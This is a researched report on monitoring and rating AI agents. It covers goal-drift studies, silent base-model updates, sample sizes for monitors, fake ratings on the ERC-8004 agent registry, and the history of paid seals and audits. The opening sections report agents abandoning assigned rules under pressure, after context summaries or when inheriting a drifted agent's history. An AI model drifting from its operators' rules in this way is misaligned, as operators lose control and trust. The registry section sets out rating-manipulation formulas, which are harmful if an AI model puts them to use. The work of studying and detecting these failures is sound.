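*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under similar pressure, these models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. But several did drift when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Most models recovered much better in a second simulation, which involved ranking emergency-room patients. A company that upgrades its base model but keeps the old conversation history should therefore check whether the new model has picked up the old one's mistakes.

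Coding agents can also break a rule more often as they work. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow. They put arguments against the rule in the code comments. When the rule favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. Agents mostly drifted towards security and privacy, although Grok Code Fast 1 also abandoned a privacy rule. A simple search for patterns in the code found violations more reliably than an LLM judge. These results support selling a monitor that keeps checking specific rules, because a check after the first task would miss most violations.

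An agent's behaviour sometimes drifts because the agent has lost a rule. Long-running agents regularly summarise their history to save space, and the summary may leave out a standing instruction such as "never email anyone outside the company". In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models in 1,323 episodes. No model broke a rule that was still in its context, but after a summary they broke it 30% of the time. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules and by 6 for general safety rules.

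Chen's results support checking whether the rules are still in the agent's context, but putting the rules back after each summary is a fix that uses fewer resources than a monitor. It reduced violations to zero and took about 47 tokens. In a smaller test, rules in the system message (the fixed instructions at the start) survived the summaries without being put back.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects that drift cuts task success from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative drop of 42%. The projection comes from 847 simulated workflows that Rath built to model how agents might drift, so it doesn't show how often real agents get worse and isn't a strong argument for monitoring their task success. Rath also uses only the first 20 interactions as a baseline, and an agent that fails 2% of the time has a 67% chance of showing no failures in that baseline.

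### When the provider changes the base model

An agent's behaviour can also change because its base model changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine model providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. Developers often request a model by a general name, which the provider can reassign to a newer version. DeepSeek, for example, used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions. Five of the nine providers document a way to request a fixed version, which avoids this reassignment.

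In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes at 189 endpoints, the addresses through which companies serve models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible first tokens of its reply. They then compared each 24-hour window with the next. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum.

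They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software, or show whether either affects a refund agent. The evidence supports selling an inexpensive monitor for changes in the base model, whose alerts prompt tests of the agent itself.

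Those tests should use the same version of the service that the agent uses. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that Grok 4's website gave scores from 10 to 92 when repeatedly asked to assess a piece of pseudo-science. Two weeks later, with no documented version change, the scores had settled between 70 and 75. The average score through Grok's developer interface stayed at 24.8, so a monitor connected there would not have detected the change. A monitor that measured only consistency would have reported the change on the website as an improvement.

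*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that companies run their own tests and block an update that fails. A company can do this if its provider lets it stay on the old version. If the provider changes the model without notice, the company can only test after the change has taken effect.

### How many outputs a monitor needs

Suppose a refund agent's failure rate doubles from 2% to 4%. A buyer might want an 80% chance of detecting this, known as 80% power, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of outputs needed in each period is approximately

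n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.04, n is about 1,140.

Agent Drift Detector's advertised starter plan costs $49 a month and covers 100 outputs. At that rate, collecting 1,140 outputs takes more than 11 months, and collecting that many for both a baseline period and a comparison period takes almost two years. One month's data is weak evidence of whether an agent has changed. An unchanged agent with a 2% failure rate has four or more failures in about 14% of months, while an agent whose rate has doubled to 4% has two or fewer in about 23% of months.

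Larger changes need far fewer outputs:

| Rise in failure rate | Outputs needed in each period | Months per period at 100 outputs a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 | 38 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 11 |
| 2% to 6% | 370 | 4 |
| 2% to 10% | 135 | 1.3 |
| 2% to 20% | 45 | 0.4 |

The last two rows are rough estimates because the formula is less accurate when there are few failures. A long track record reduces the number of new outputs a company needs. If it already knows from many thousands of refunds that the old rate was 2%, about 480 are enough to detect a rise to 4%.

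These numbers assume that someone correctly marks each output as a success or failure, and that the monitor makes only one comparison. A monitor that ran a fresh test every day at the 5% level would raise about 18 false alarms a year for an agent that never changed. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but require more data. A run of difficult claims after Christmas could also raise the failure rate of an agent that hasn't changed.

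Agent Drift Detector scores outputs from 0 to 100 instead of counting failures, and a score carries more information than a pass or fail. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the formula for averages requires only about 10 outputs in each period to detect a 15% fall from 83. So the starter plan can detect a large change in wording within days, but it can't detect a doubling of wrong refunds within a year unless the wording changes too.

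Some signals need even less data. One payment to an unfamiliar bank account is enough to justify a look, and Aurva watches for events of this sort. Using the token probabilities of one-token replies, Chauvin and colleagues could often detect a single step of extra training in small models. They estimate that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year per endpoint.

A company can also run the same test claims before and after an update. If the new version fails six claims that the old one handled correctly, and fixes none, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. This figure holds only if the agent gives stable answers, so the company should run each claim several times. At the 15 cents per claim assumed earlier, running 200 claims five times on both versions would cost $300.

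## A public registry where anyone can rate an agent

A company that monitors only its own refund agent may need a year to notice that wrong refunds have doubled. If every company using that agent published its results in one place, the evidence would build up much faster. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is an attempt to create such a place. It is a draft standard for public registries of AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company can edit. The standard was proposed in August 2025, and the first registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

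The standard describes three registries: one for agents' identities, one for feedback, and one for validation, meaning independent checks of an agent's work.

### How registration and rating work

To register an agent, its owner sends a transaction from a wallet, an account that anyone can open without giving a name. The identity registry creates a numbered token for the agent and links it to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses where others can reach it. The owner can leave the link empty, change the file later or sell the token. Feedback is attached to the token's number, so a buyer also gets the old ratings and keeps them even after linking the token to a different agent.

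A client rates an agent by sending the feedback registry the agent's number, a value, and up to two tags for what the value measures, such as "uptime". According to Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a guide to one copy of the software, the value can stand for a percentage, a time or a sum of money. The client can also link to a file with a comment, the task or tool involved, and proof of payment, but all of this is optional. Withdrawing a rating marks it as revoked without deleting it. Anyone can attach a reply, for example to show that a customer got a refund.

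The registry rejects ratings from the wallets of an agent's owner and authorised operators, but it doesn't check whether other raters have used the agent. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows an early record that gives an agent 100 and tags it "gas-efficient" and "secure". The comment praises the governance features around ERC-8004 and never mentions the agent. In another record (Quicknode, 2026), a reviewer gives an agent 95 for "successRate" after reading its description and checking that it responds.

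### What the registries contain

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, June 2026, revised October) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found 173,473 registered agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
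| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median fee to record a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as probable fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The paper's abstract describes the agents in the second row as having a "live" endpoint, but the count includes any service the file declares, whether or not it works. The abstract also gives slightly different figures for the last row (15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%). The table's figures match the paper's counts of agents.

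An empty registration isn't necessarily suspicious, because owners may reserve a number before their agent is ready, and some platforms register agents for their users. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. But the total number of registrations is a very poor measure of how many agents are available for use. The same description of a trading agent appears on 49,187 registrations, almost all of them on BNB Smart Chain.

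### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

The registry can average an agent's ratings on request. Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that such an average must meet before anyone can rely on it, and found that the average over all reviewers and tags meets none of them.

An average is meaningful only if the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale. If one customer gives a refund agent 95 out of 100 and another records "reachable: 1", meaning yes, the average is 48. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 recorded revenue. Averaging only ratings with the same tag doesn't always solve this. The 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4 and an upper quartile of 86, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

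A few hostile ratings shouldn't be able to move the score wherever the attacker likes. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, one new rating can move the mean to any target τ:

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero, and the registry would accept it. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would block this trick, but an attacker could still submit many high ratings. The number of 100s needed to raise the mean to τ is

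k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ), rounded up

An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, and submitting them would cost about 3 cents on Base. Among tags that seem to use a 0–100 scale, the median agent needs only one such rating.

Each rating should also come from a real interaction. On each chain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of transfer used by x402, a payment system for agents. The rest may still have used the agents they rated, if those agents were free or the reviewers paid by card or from another wallet.

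Finally, manipulating a score should cost more than it can earn. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. That ratio overstates the incentive to cheat, since an attacker who fakes a rating doesn't collect the agent's whole income, and few people would commit fraud for 70 cents. The incentive would grow if other systems used these scores to set spending limits, as Sharif's proposal does with its own scores, because a fake rating would still cost a fraction of a cent.

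### How reliable the fake-reviewer flag is

An owner can easily evade the rule against rating one's own agent through a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. The owner opens a new wallet, puts a little money in it to cover fees, and rates the agent from there.

Xiong and colleagues looked for such reviewers by checking who first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. They put B and C in the same group if A first funded B and B first funded C. They also linked reviewers on different blockchains who had the same first funder. They counted reviewers with a shared source as probable Sybils.

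Unrelated people can have the same first funder. If someone buys cryptocurrency on an exchange and withdraws it to a new wallet, the exchange may be that wallet's first funder, as it may be for thousands of strangers' wallets. Xiong and colleagues exclude funding by smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they don't mention excluding exchanges or test the flag on reviewers known to be independent.

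This problem gets worse as the number of reviewers rises. Suppose that 1% of honest reviewers got their first money from a particular exchange wallet. In a pool of 76 honest reviewers, one funded by that wallet would have about a 53% chance of sharing it with at least one other, while in a pool of 3,073 this would be practically certain. Some of the difference between BNB Smart Chain's 59.2% and Base's 90.6% could therefore come from pool size.

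The flag may also have misjudged some genuine customers. It caught 713 of the 770 ratings on Base that included proof of payment. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that the proof means little, since anyone can write anything in that field. But in their appendix they trace 668 of the payment references to real transfers into one escrow account, which holds a client's money until the job is done. At least 611 flagged ratings must therefore refer to a real payment, though the reviewers may have paid their own agents or copied someone else's payment reference.

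The flag can also miss fakes. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets then did nothing more. The flag ignores funding by smart contracts, so the researchers found this group separately, by tracing the contract's payments back to the operator's own wallet.

Other evidence supports the main finding even if the exact percentages are wrong. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets funded by the same source wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all feedback there. Of their scores, 73% were exactly 70. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a registration file at the end of the study, so it is unclear what most of their reviewers were rating. RNWY's *Why AI Agents Need Watchtowers* (2026) describes an agent with more than 1,500 perfect ratings, all from wallets with no earlier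 transactions. RNWY sells reputation analysis, so it has an interest in such findings.

Automated ratings aren't always meant to deceive. A service that tests thousands of agents from several wallets would also be flagged. Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. The Ethereum result looks most like reviewers promoting particular agents, especially since the median increase was 15.9 points for agents with a valid file and a declared service.

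### Which repairs would help

Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test of whether an agent is live, and a fixed unit and range for each tag. These changes would take little effort and would prevent a yes-or-no answer from counting as 1 out of 100. A website can also apply similar rules itself. For example, Quicknode's explorer (2026) calculates its feedback score only from values between 0 and 100 with suitable tags.

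They also propose replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, and limiting how much each reviewer counts. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median protects against a dishonest minority, but flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings on Base. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit when they simulated attacks on Cairn, their own rating system for agents and tools. Raters who gave every peer a zero did little harm until they approached half of all raters, at which point the system wrongly condemned nearly all the honest agents.

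Requiring a verified payment would work better against false complaints than against false praise. A reviewer would have to buy something from a rival to attack it, but an owner who pays their own agent gets the money back, minus fees. If a fake customer pays $1 and the payment platform keeps 10%, the rating costs 10 cents, which is almost 40 times today's fee on Base but still very little. Xiong and colleagues also suggest weighting ratings by the amount paid, or requiring a deposit that the reviewer loses after a successful dispute. A deposit would be harder for a faker to recover, but someone would have to judge the disputes.

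Their last proposal is to cap the influence of each group of wallets with a common funder, and to ban an agent owner's group from rating that agent. If the registry treated an exchange as a common funder, thousands of the exchange's customers could share one reviewer's influence. To avoid this, the registry would need a list of exchanges or proof that reviewers are different people.

### The protocol's authors and later changes

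ERC-8004 was designed for other services to decide which reviewers to trust, and it never presented the raw average as a finished score. The registry now requires anyone requesting an average to supply a list of reviewers. A shop that accepts ratings only from ten companies it knows would avoid most of the fakes, but it would find no ratings for most agents.

According to RNWY, co-author Davide Crapis said in February 2026 that independent "watchtowers" should test agents and post the results in the same registry. One watchtower already runs weekly tests, but they check only whether an agent's services respond. RNWY also reports that the team considered requiring proof of payment but decided against tying the standard to a particular payment system. That objection applies less to a rule that accepts several kinds of proof than to one that accepts only x402. Xiong and colleagues sent their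 main findings to the Ethereum team and revised their paper after getting its feedback.

An earlier version of the standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8004* (late 2025), limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required an agent's signed permission before a client could rate it. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, one participant argued for dropping both the permission and the mandatory score, because permission discouraged feedback without stopping Sybils. The registries that opened in January have neither the permission requirement nor the 0–100 limit. Dropping the permission makes sense, because an agent could have refused it to customers who were likely to complain. Removing the limit allowed more kinds of measurement, but it also made the −155,000 attack possible.

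The validation registry could provide better evidence because it would record checks of an agent's work. For example, a validator might repeat the job and lose a deposit if it cheats. But Xiong and colleagues still reported no working deployment on the three main networks in their October revision. When 0G Labs (2026) announced that the standard had reached its blockchain in June, it listed only the identity and reputation registries. A companion draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, would let verifiers post their results to the validation registry. They would give each agent a risk score from 0 to 100, but only the agent's wallet holder could see the details.

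### Popularity on Moltbook

Even votes from real, separate users may not measure quality. Chard and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents can vote for each other's comments. They had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, grade about three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters. An agent's average grade had a correlation of only 0.03 with its upvotes and 0.02 with its karma, the site's overall popularity score. Median karma was 117 for agents with low grades and 116 for those with high grades.

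Three comments are a small sample, and noisy grades make a correlation look weaker than it is. But even if only a quarter of the variation in average grades reflected real differences between agents, correcting for the noise would raise the correlation from 0.03 to only 0.06.

A bigger doubt is whether the judge graded the comments correctly. Chard and colleagues had a second model, Claude Sonnet, regrade 3,306 of them, and its grades correlated with the first judge's at 0.85. But the tests of LLM judges showed that consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and both models may favor careful reasoning when other agents on Moltbook don't. The low-graded comments were mostly lazy or self-promoting, which is a poor guide to whether an agent would send a refund to the right person. A stronger test would compare both the votes and the grades with how well the same agents did on tasks with a known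 right answer.

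## How paid seals, ratings and audits performed in other markets

On the public registries, praising a bad agent is as easy as praising a good one. Paid seals and audits are supposed to make praise harder to get. Companies have sold them to websites, borrowers and factories for decades, and researchers have compared some of the results with what the rated companies did.

### When a certificate separates good sellers from bad

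George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) used the example of used cars to show how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't tell them from bad ones. The same could happen with agents. Suppose half the refund agents on sale are worth $10,000 a year to a buyer, half are worth $2,000, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer will pay at most the average, $6,000. If a good agent costs $7,000 a year to provide, its developer will stop selling it, and buyers who realise this will pay only $2,000 for the agents that remain.

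A certificate can prevent this if good sellers find it worth getting and bad sellers don't:

cost of passing for a good seller < value of the certificate < cost of passing for a bad seller

The cost of passing includes any failed attempts. Suppose a certificate is worth $20,000 to a developer and each attempt costs $5,000. An agent with a 25% chance of passing needs four attempts on average, which cost $20,000, so a developer with a worse agent would lose money on average. If an attempt costs only $500, even an agent with a 3% chance is worth entering. The test therefore needs to be very strict if attempts are cheap. The owner of a bad agent may need only about an hour of repairs to get a high score on The Pitstop's free scan.

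Some developers of bad agents won't know their agents are bad. They will apply in good faith and the cost won't deter them, so the test has to detect the bad agents.

### When inflating a score pays

Even a strict test is useless if the rater doesn't apply it honestly. A rater that depends on fees from the companies it rates gains from inflating a score if

F > p × L

where F is the income it would lose by being strict, p is the chance that someone catches the inflated score, and L is what the rater would lose if that happened. Suppose a client pays $20,000 a year and would stay for five years, so F is $100,000. If p is 2% and L is $3 million, the expected loss is $60,000 and inflating pays. For a larger rater with $20 million to lose, the expected loss is $400,000 and honesty pays.

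A rater can inflate a score without lying, by choosing an easier test or giving a client the benefit of the doubt. For AI agents, the chance of being caught is probably low, because without published incident rates a buyer can't easily show that a score was too high.

### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe was the best-known seller of privacy seals for websites in the 2000s and charged up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked whether the sites that displayed TRUSTe's seal deserved trust. It used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs it found on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware.

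Edelman compared about half a million popular sites, including some with a rival seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau.

| | TRUSTe seal | No TRUSTe seal | BBBOnLine privacy seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 924 | 528,457 | 287 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 | 3 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In this sample, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, so a visitor who saw it had slightly more reason to distrust the site. The difference remained when Edelman accounted for traffic and type of web address, and also among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, where SiteAdvisor had more chances to find a fault.

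BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly, but the evidence that its seal was better is weak. The difference between its members and other sites wasn't statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate was worse for members, though that difference wasn't significant either.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's result. If 100 of 1,000 applicants are untrustworthy, and TRUSTe rejects 120 applicants, including 50 of the untrustworthy ones, then 5.7% of the 880 certified sites are still untrustworthy. That is more than twice the rate among other sites, because untrustworthy sites are so common among the applicants.

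A better defence of TRUSTe is that its seal and the tests covered different things. TRUSTe certified privacy practices, largely from what sites reported about themselves, and had no rule against bundling adware. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good behaviour. Buyers of AI agents could easily make the same mistake with a "trust score" that mostly measures paperwork.

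TRUSTe's members also seem to have got worse over time. The first were well-known, reputable companies, and none of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests. By January 2006, 3.4% of the 1,554 members were. Edelman had to assume that sites hadn't changed their behaviour since joining, so the trend is less certain than the comparison. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and decided that none required a member to change anything.

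The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013, which its website had promised to every seal holder. In November 2014, TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle, without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. The payment was less than $200 per missed review, which may well be less than a proper review would have cost. The order added some deterrence because each future violation could bring a penalty of up to $16,000.

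Skipped reviews would do more harm with agents, because a new base model can change an agent's behaviour overnight. Inflated scores would also be harder to catch, because most business agents aren't open to the public. SiteAdvisor could test TRUSTe's members without permission because anyone can visit a website. Outsiders could still test agents that deal with the public, such as a shop's support agent.

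### Credit ratings before 2008

Bond raters originally charged investors, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the borrowers it rated, and S&P did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two companies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds expected to bring in larger fees or with lower credit quality, which suggests that the fees caused the increase.

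Later evidence supports this. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies from 2011. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from one agency paid by borrowers and another paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the inequality predicts. Griffin and Tang studied ratings of CDOs, bundles of debt that investors bought in slices. They found that one agency's surveillance team, which monitored existing ratings, was more accurate than its team that dealt with new business. The size of the difference predicted later downgrades.

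An agent rater could borrow this arrangement by having staff with no sales targets rescore a sample of agents and publishing both sets of scores. But bonds had default records to show which team was right, and agents don't yet have an equivalent. Regulators in many countries also wrote credit ratings into their rules, which kept up demand for ratings whether or not investors believed them. Agent buyers are better off in this respect, since a company buying a refund agent can usually ignore a score it doesn't trust.

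### ESG ratings disagree without any inflation

Changing who pays doesn't ensure that a rating measures the right thing. ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, are a good example because investors pay for most of them. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six leading ESG raters and found that the correlation between pairs averaged 0.54, ranging from 0.38 to 0.71.

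The study traced 56% of the disagreement between raters to measurement, meaning that they used different indicators for the same thing, such as lawsuits or staff turnover for labour practices. Another 38% came from scope, because some raters included topics that others left out. Differences in how raters weighted the topics explained only 6%. The study also found that a rater with a good overall opinion of a company tended to give it better marks in unrelated categories.

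Disagreement on this scale lets a company look good without any rater inflating a score. Suppose six raters' scores have this average correlation and follow a bell curve. If a company of average quality shows customers only its best score, that score will typically be 0.86 standard deviations above average, or higher than about 80% of companies' scores.

Agent raters probably disagree even more than ESG raters, because their scopes hardly overlap. AgentVault counts legal paperwork, Mnemom grades reasoning traces, and VaryOn looks for hidden commissions. The formula may also matter more than it does in ESG, since the same agent can get very different scores depending on whether a rater uses averages, caps or zeros. A buyer can reduce the problem by choosing the rater before the seller does, or by asking for every score the agent has received.

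### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on how to fix paid audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants have had to send the regulator an annual audit with air and water pollution readings. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The average price was about $480, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, which suggests that some auditors skipped some measurements.

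The plants, the auditors and the regulator all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable, despite seemingly strict rules. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it and left the rest under the old system. The new arrangement made four changes, each affecting at least one term in the rater's inequality.

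| Change | How it worked | Effect on the auditor's incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers chose the plant's auditor | Lowers F, because the plant can't reward leniency with more work |
| Central pool | A common fund paid about $900 per audit, whatever the result | Lowers F and covers the cost of real measurements |
| Repeat checks | Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of readings again, without warning | Raises p |
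| Pay for accuracy, in the second year | Auditors earned about $700, $800 or $1,050 per audit, depending on how closely they matched the repeat checks | Raises L |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. For particulates from boiler chimneys, auditors there had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, including 73% between 75% and 100% of the limit. The surprise checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that were low enough to pass but not so low that they attracted attention.

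Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement reduced this by 80%, to about 5%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. These firms reported more violations at the plants where they had the new incentives, so the improvement wasn't due to better auditors.

Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those at the other plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator punished them most severely. When a reading was more than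 ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or power cuts, compared with under 10% when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because all the plants in the new arrangement got the whole package. Pay for accuracy and surprise checks may each have helped, since reported pollution jumped when the pay began, and auditors under the old system became more accurate after a surprise check at one of their plants. Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have helped, because an auditor could have taken the money and still made up the readings. The study lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with auditors if it had run longer.

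Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per plant. The regulator changed its rules in response to the study. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, guidelines issued in 2015 require random assignment of auditors. The research funder 3ie notes that the new rules cited the study.

Repeat checks would suit agents well because rerunning a test is cheap. The country-bias test described earlier cost about $330 in model calls, so repeating it for one agent in five would add an average of about $66 per agent. But the second tester would need the same version of the agent. The median repeat check in Gujarat came 10 days after the audit, and a developer can change an agent several times in that time. Keeping a frozen copy of the agent would solve this only if the base model's supplier also kept the old version of the model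 available.

Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat's regulator could cut off water and electricity to a plant that didn't submit an audit, but a developer who dislikes its assigned auditor can go without a certificate. Someone with power over developers, such as an insurer, a large marketplace or a group of big customers, would have to require certificates from assigned auditors. Gujarat also had legal limits for each pollutant. An auditor can accurately report that an agent sends 2% of refunds to the wrong customer, but nobody has decided whether that error rate should pass.

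### The allegations against Delve

A SOC 2 report is an auditor's account of whether a company has the security controls it claims to have. Software companies show these reports to customers and usually pay for the audits themselves. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for the audits and can introduce them to auditors. It had more than 1,700 customers in March 2026 and a valuation of $300 million.

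That month an anonymous Substack post, DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026), accused the company of producing fake evidence and skipping major requirements. It also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that the audit firms approved the reports without real checks. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a one-sided account, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typo.

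Delve denies this. It says in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that licensed, independent auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that customers may choose their own auditor. It attributes the similar wording to standard templates and says its pre-written board minutes and policies are only starting points for customers to edit.

Delve's second reply, in April, was more apologetic. Its chief executive, Kaushik, writes in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company grew quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Kaushik says Delve is removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free new audits, and halting automation that interacts with auditors' work. Kaushik also blames an attacker who allegedly bought the product under false pretences and stole internal data, and says the posts mix fabricated claims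 with material taken out of context.

The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported on 9 April that the startup accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve. Delve co-founder Selin Kocalar described this as "parting ways". On 21 May, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) still called the claims against Delve allegations. Chio runs Coverbase, another vendor in the field. The evidence cited here doesn't prove the accusations, and Delve's promise of new audits isn't an admission that the old ones were fake.

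Similar wording is weak evidence, because hundreds of companies can use the same template to describe the same password policy. Identical records of what the auditor tested and found would be more revealing, because they would be hard to explain across companies with different systems. If the documents were stolen, that wouldn't make them false.

The case also shows why F can be much larger than one client's fee. If a platform sends an audit firm 100 clients a year at $5,000 each, the firm could lose $500,000 a year if the platform stops referring clients. That gives it a reason to be lenient with all 100, even if none of them asks for it. Platforms that build or monitor agents could have the same influence over certifiers if they start recommending certifiers to their customers.

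### When reputation keeps raters honest

A rater's reputation can be worth more than any one fee. Inc. reported that customers including Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x said they were leaving Delve soon after the accusations, before anyone had proved them. Even in Gujarat's old system, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy charged higher prices. They also suggest that a market with a few large raters gives better incentives, since each has more to lose, but add that recent US history shows this isn't enough without oversight. Fines or lawsuits can increase the potential loss, and AIUC-1 tries to increase it by tying its certificate to insurance.

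A rater that relies on repeat business from buyers who read its scores gains from a reputation for accuracy, but one that relies on the companies it rates may gain from a reputation for leniency, as Gujarat's auditors did. This favours products like Collibra's, where the reader of the score pays for it.

A good reputation also does less to deter a rater from inflating scores once it has started. Suppose each inflated score independently has a 2% chance of exposing the rater with $20 million to lose. The first one adds $400,000 to its expected loss, four times the $100,000 in fees it protects. But the rater can lose its reputation only once. After 70 inflated scores, the chance of exposure is already about 76%, and one more adds less than $100,000 to the expected loss, so each further inflated score is profitable.

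Stricter standards don't guarantee a rater customers either. BBBOnLine required applicants to meet about three dozen rules and join a local Better Business Bureau, and it had a backlog of applications. It had issued only 631 privacy seals when Edelman wrote, and later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

Companies learn how a seal affects sales much faster than buyers learn whether it indicates safety. Edelman points out that a website can show its seal to a random half of visitors and compare purchases. An agent developer could run the same test on a trust badge and have an answer within weeks, but its customers might need thousands of agent-months of data to find out whether agents with the badge cause fewer incidents.

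## AIUC-1, a certificate tied to insurance

TRUSTe owed visitors nothing when a website with its seal sent them spam. AIUC also sells insurance on the agents it certifies, so it could lose money on an undeserved certificate even if no buyer complains.

### What the standard requires

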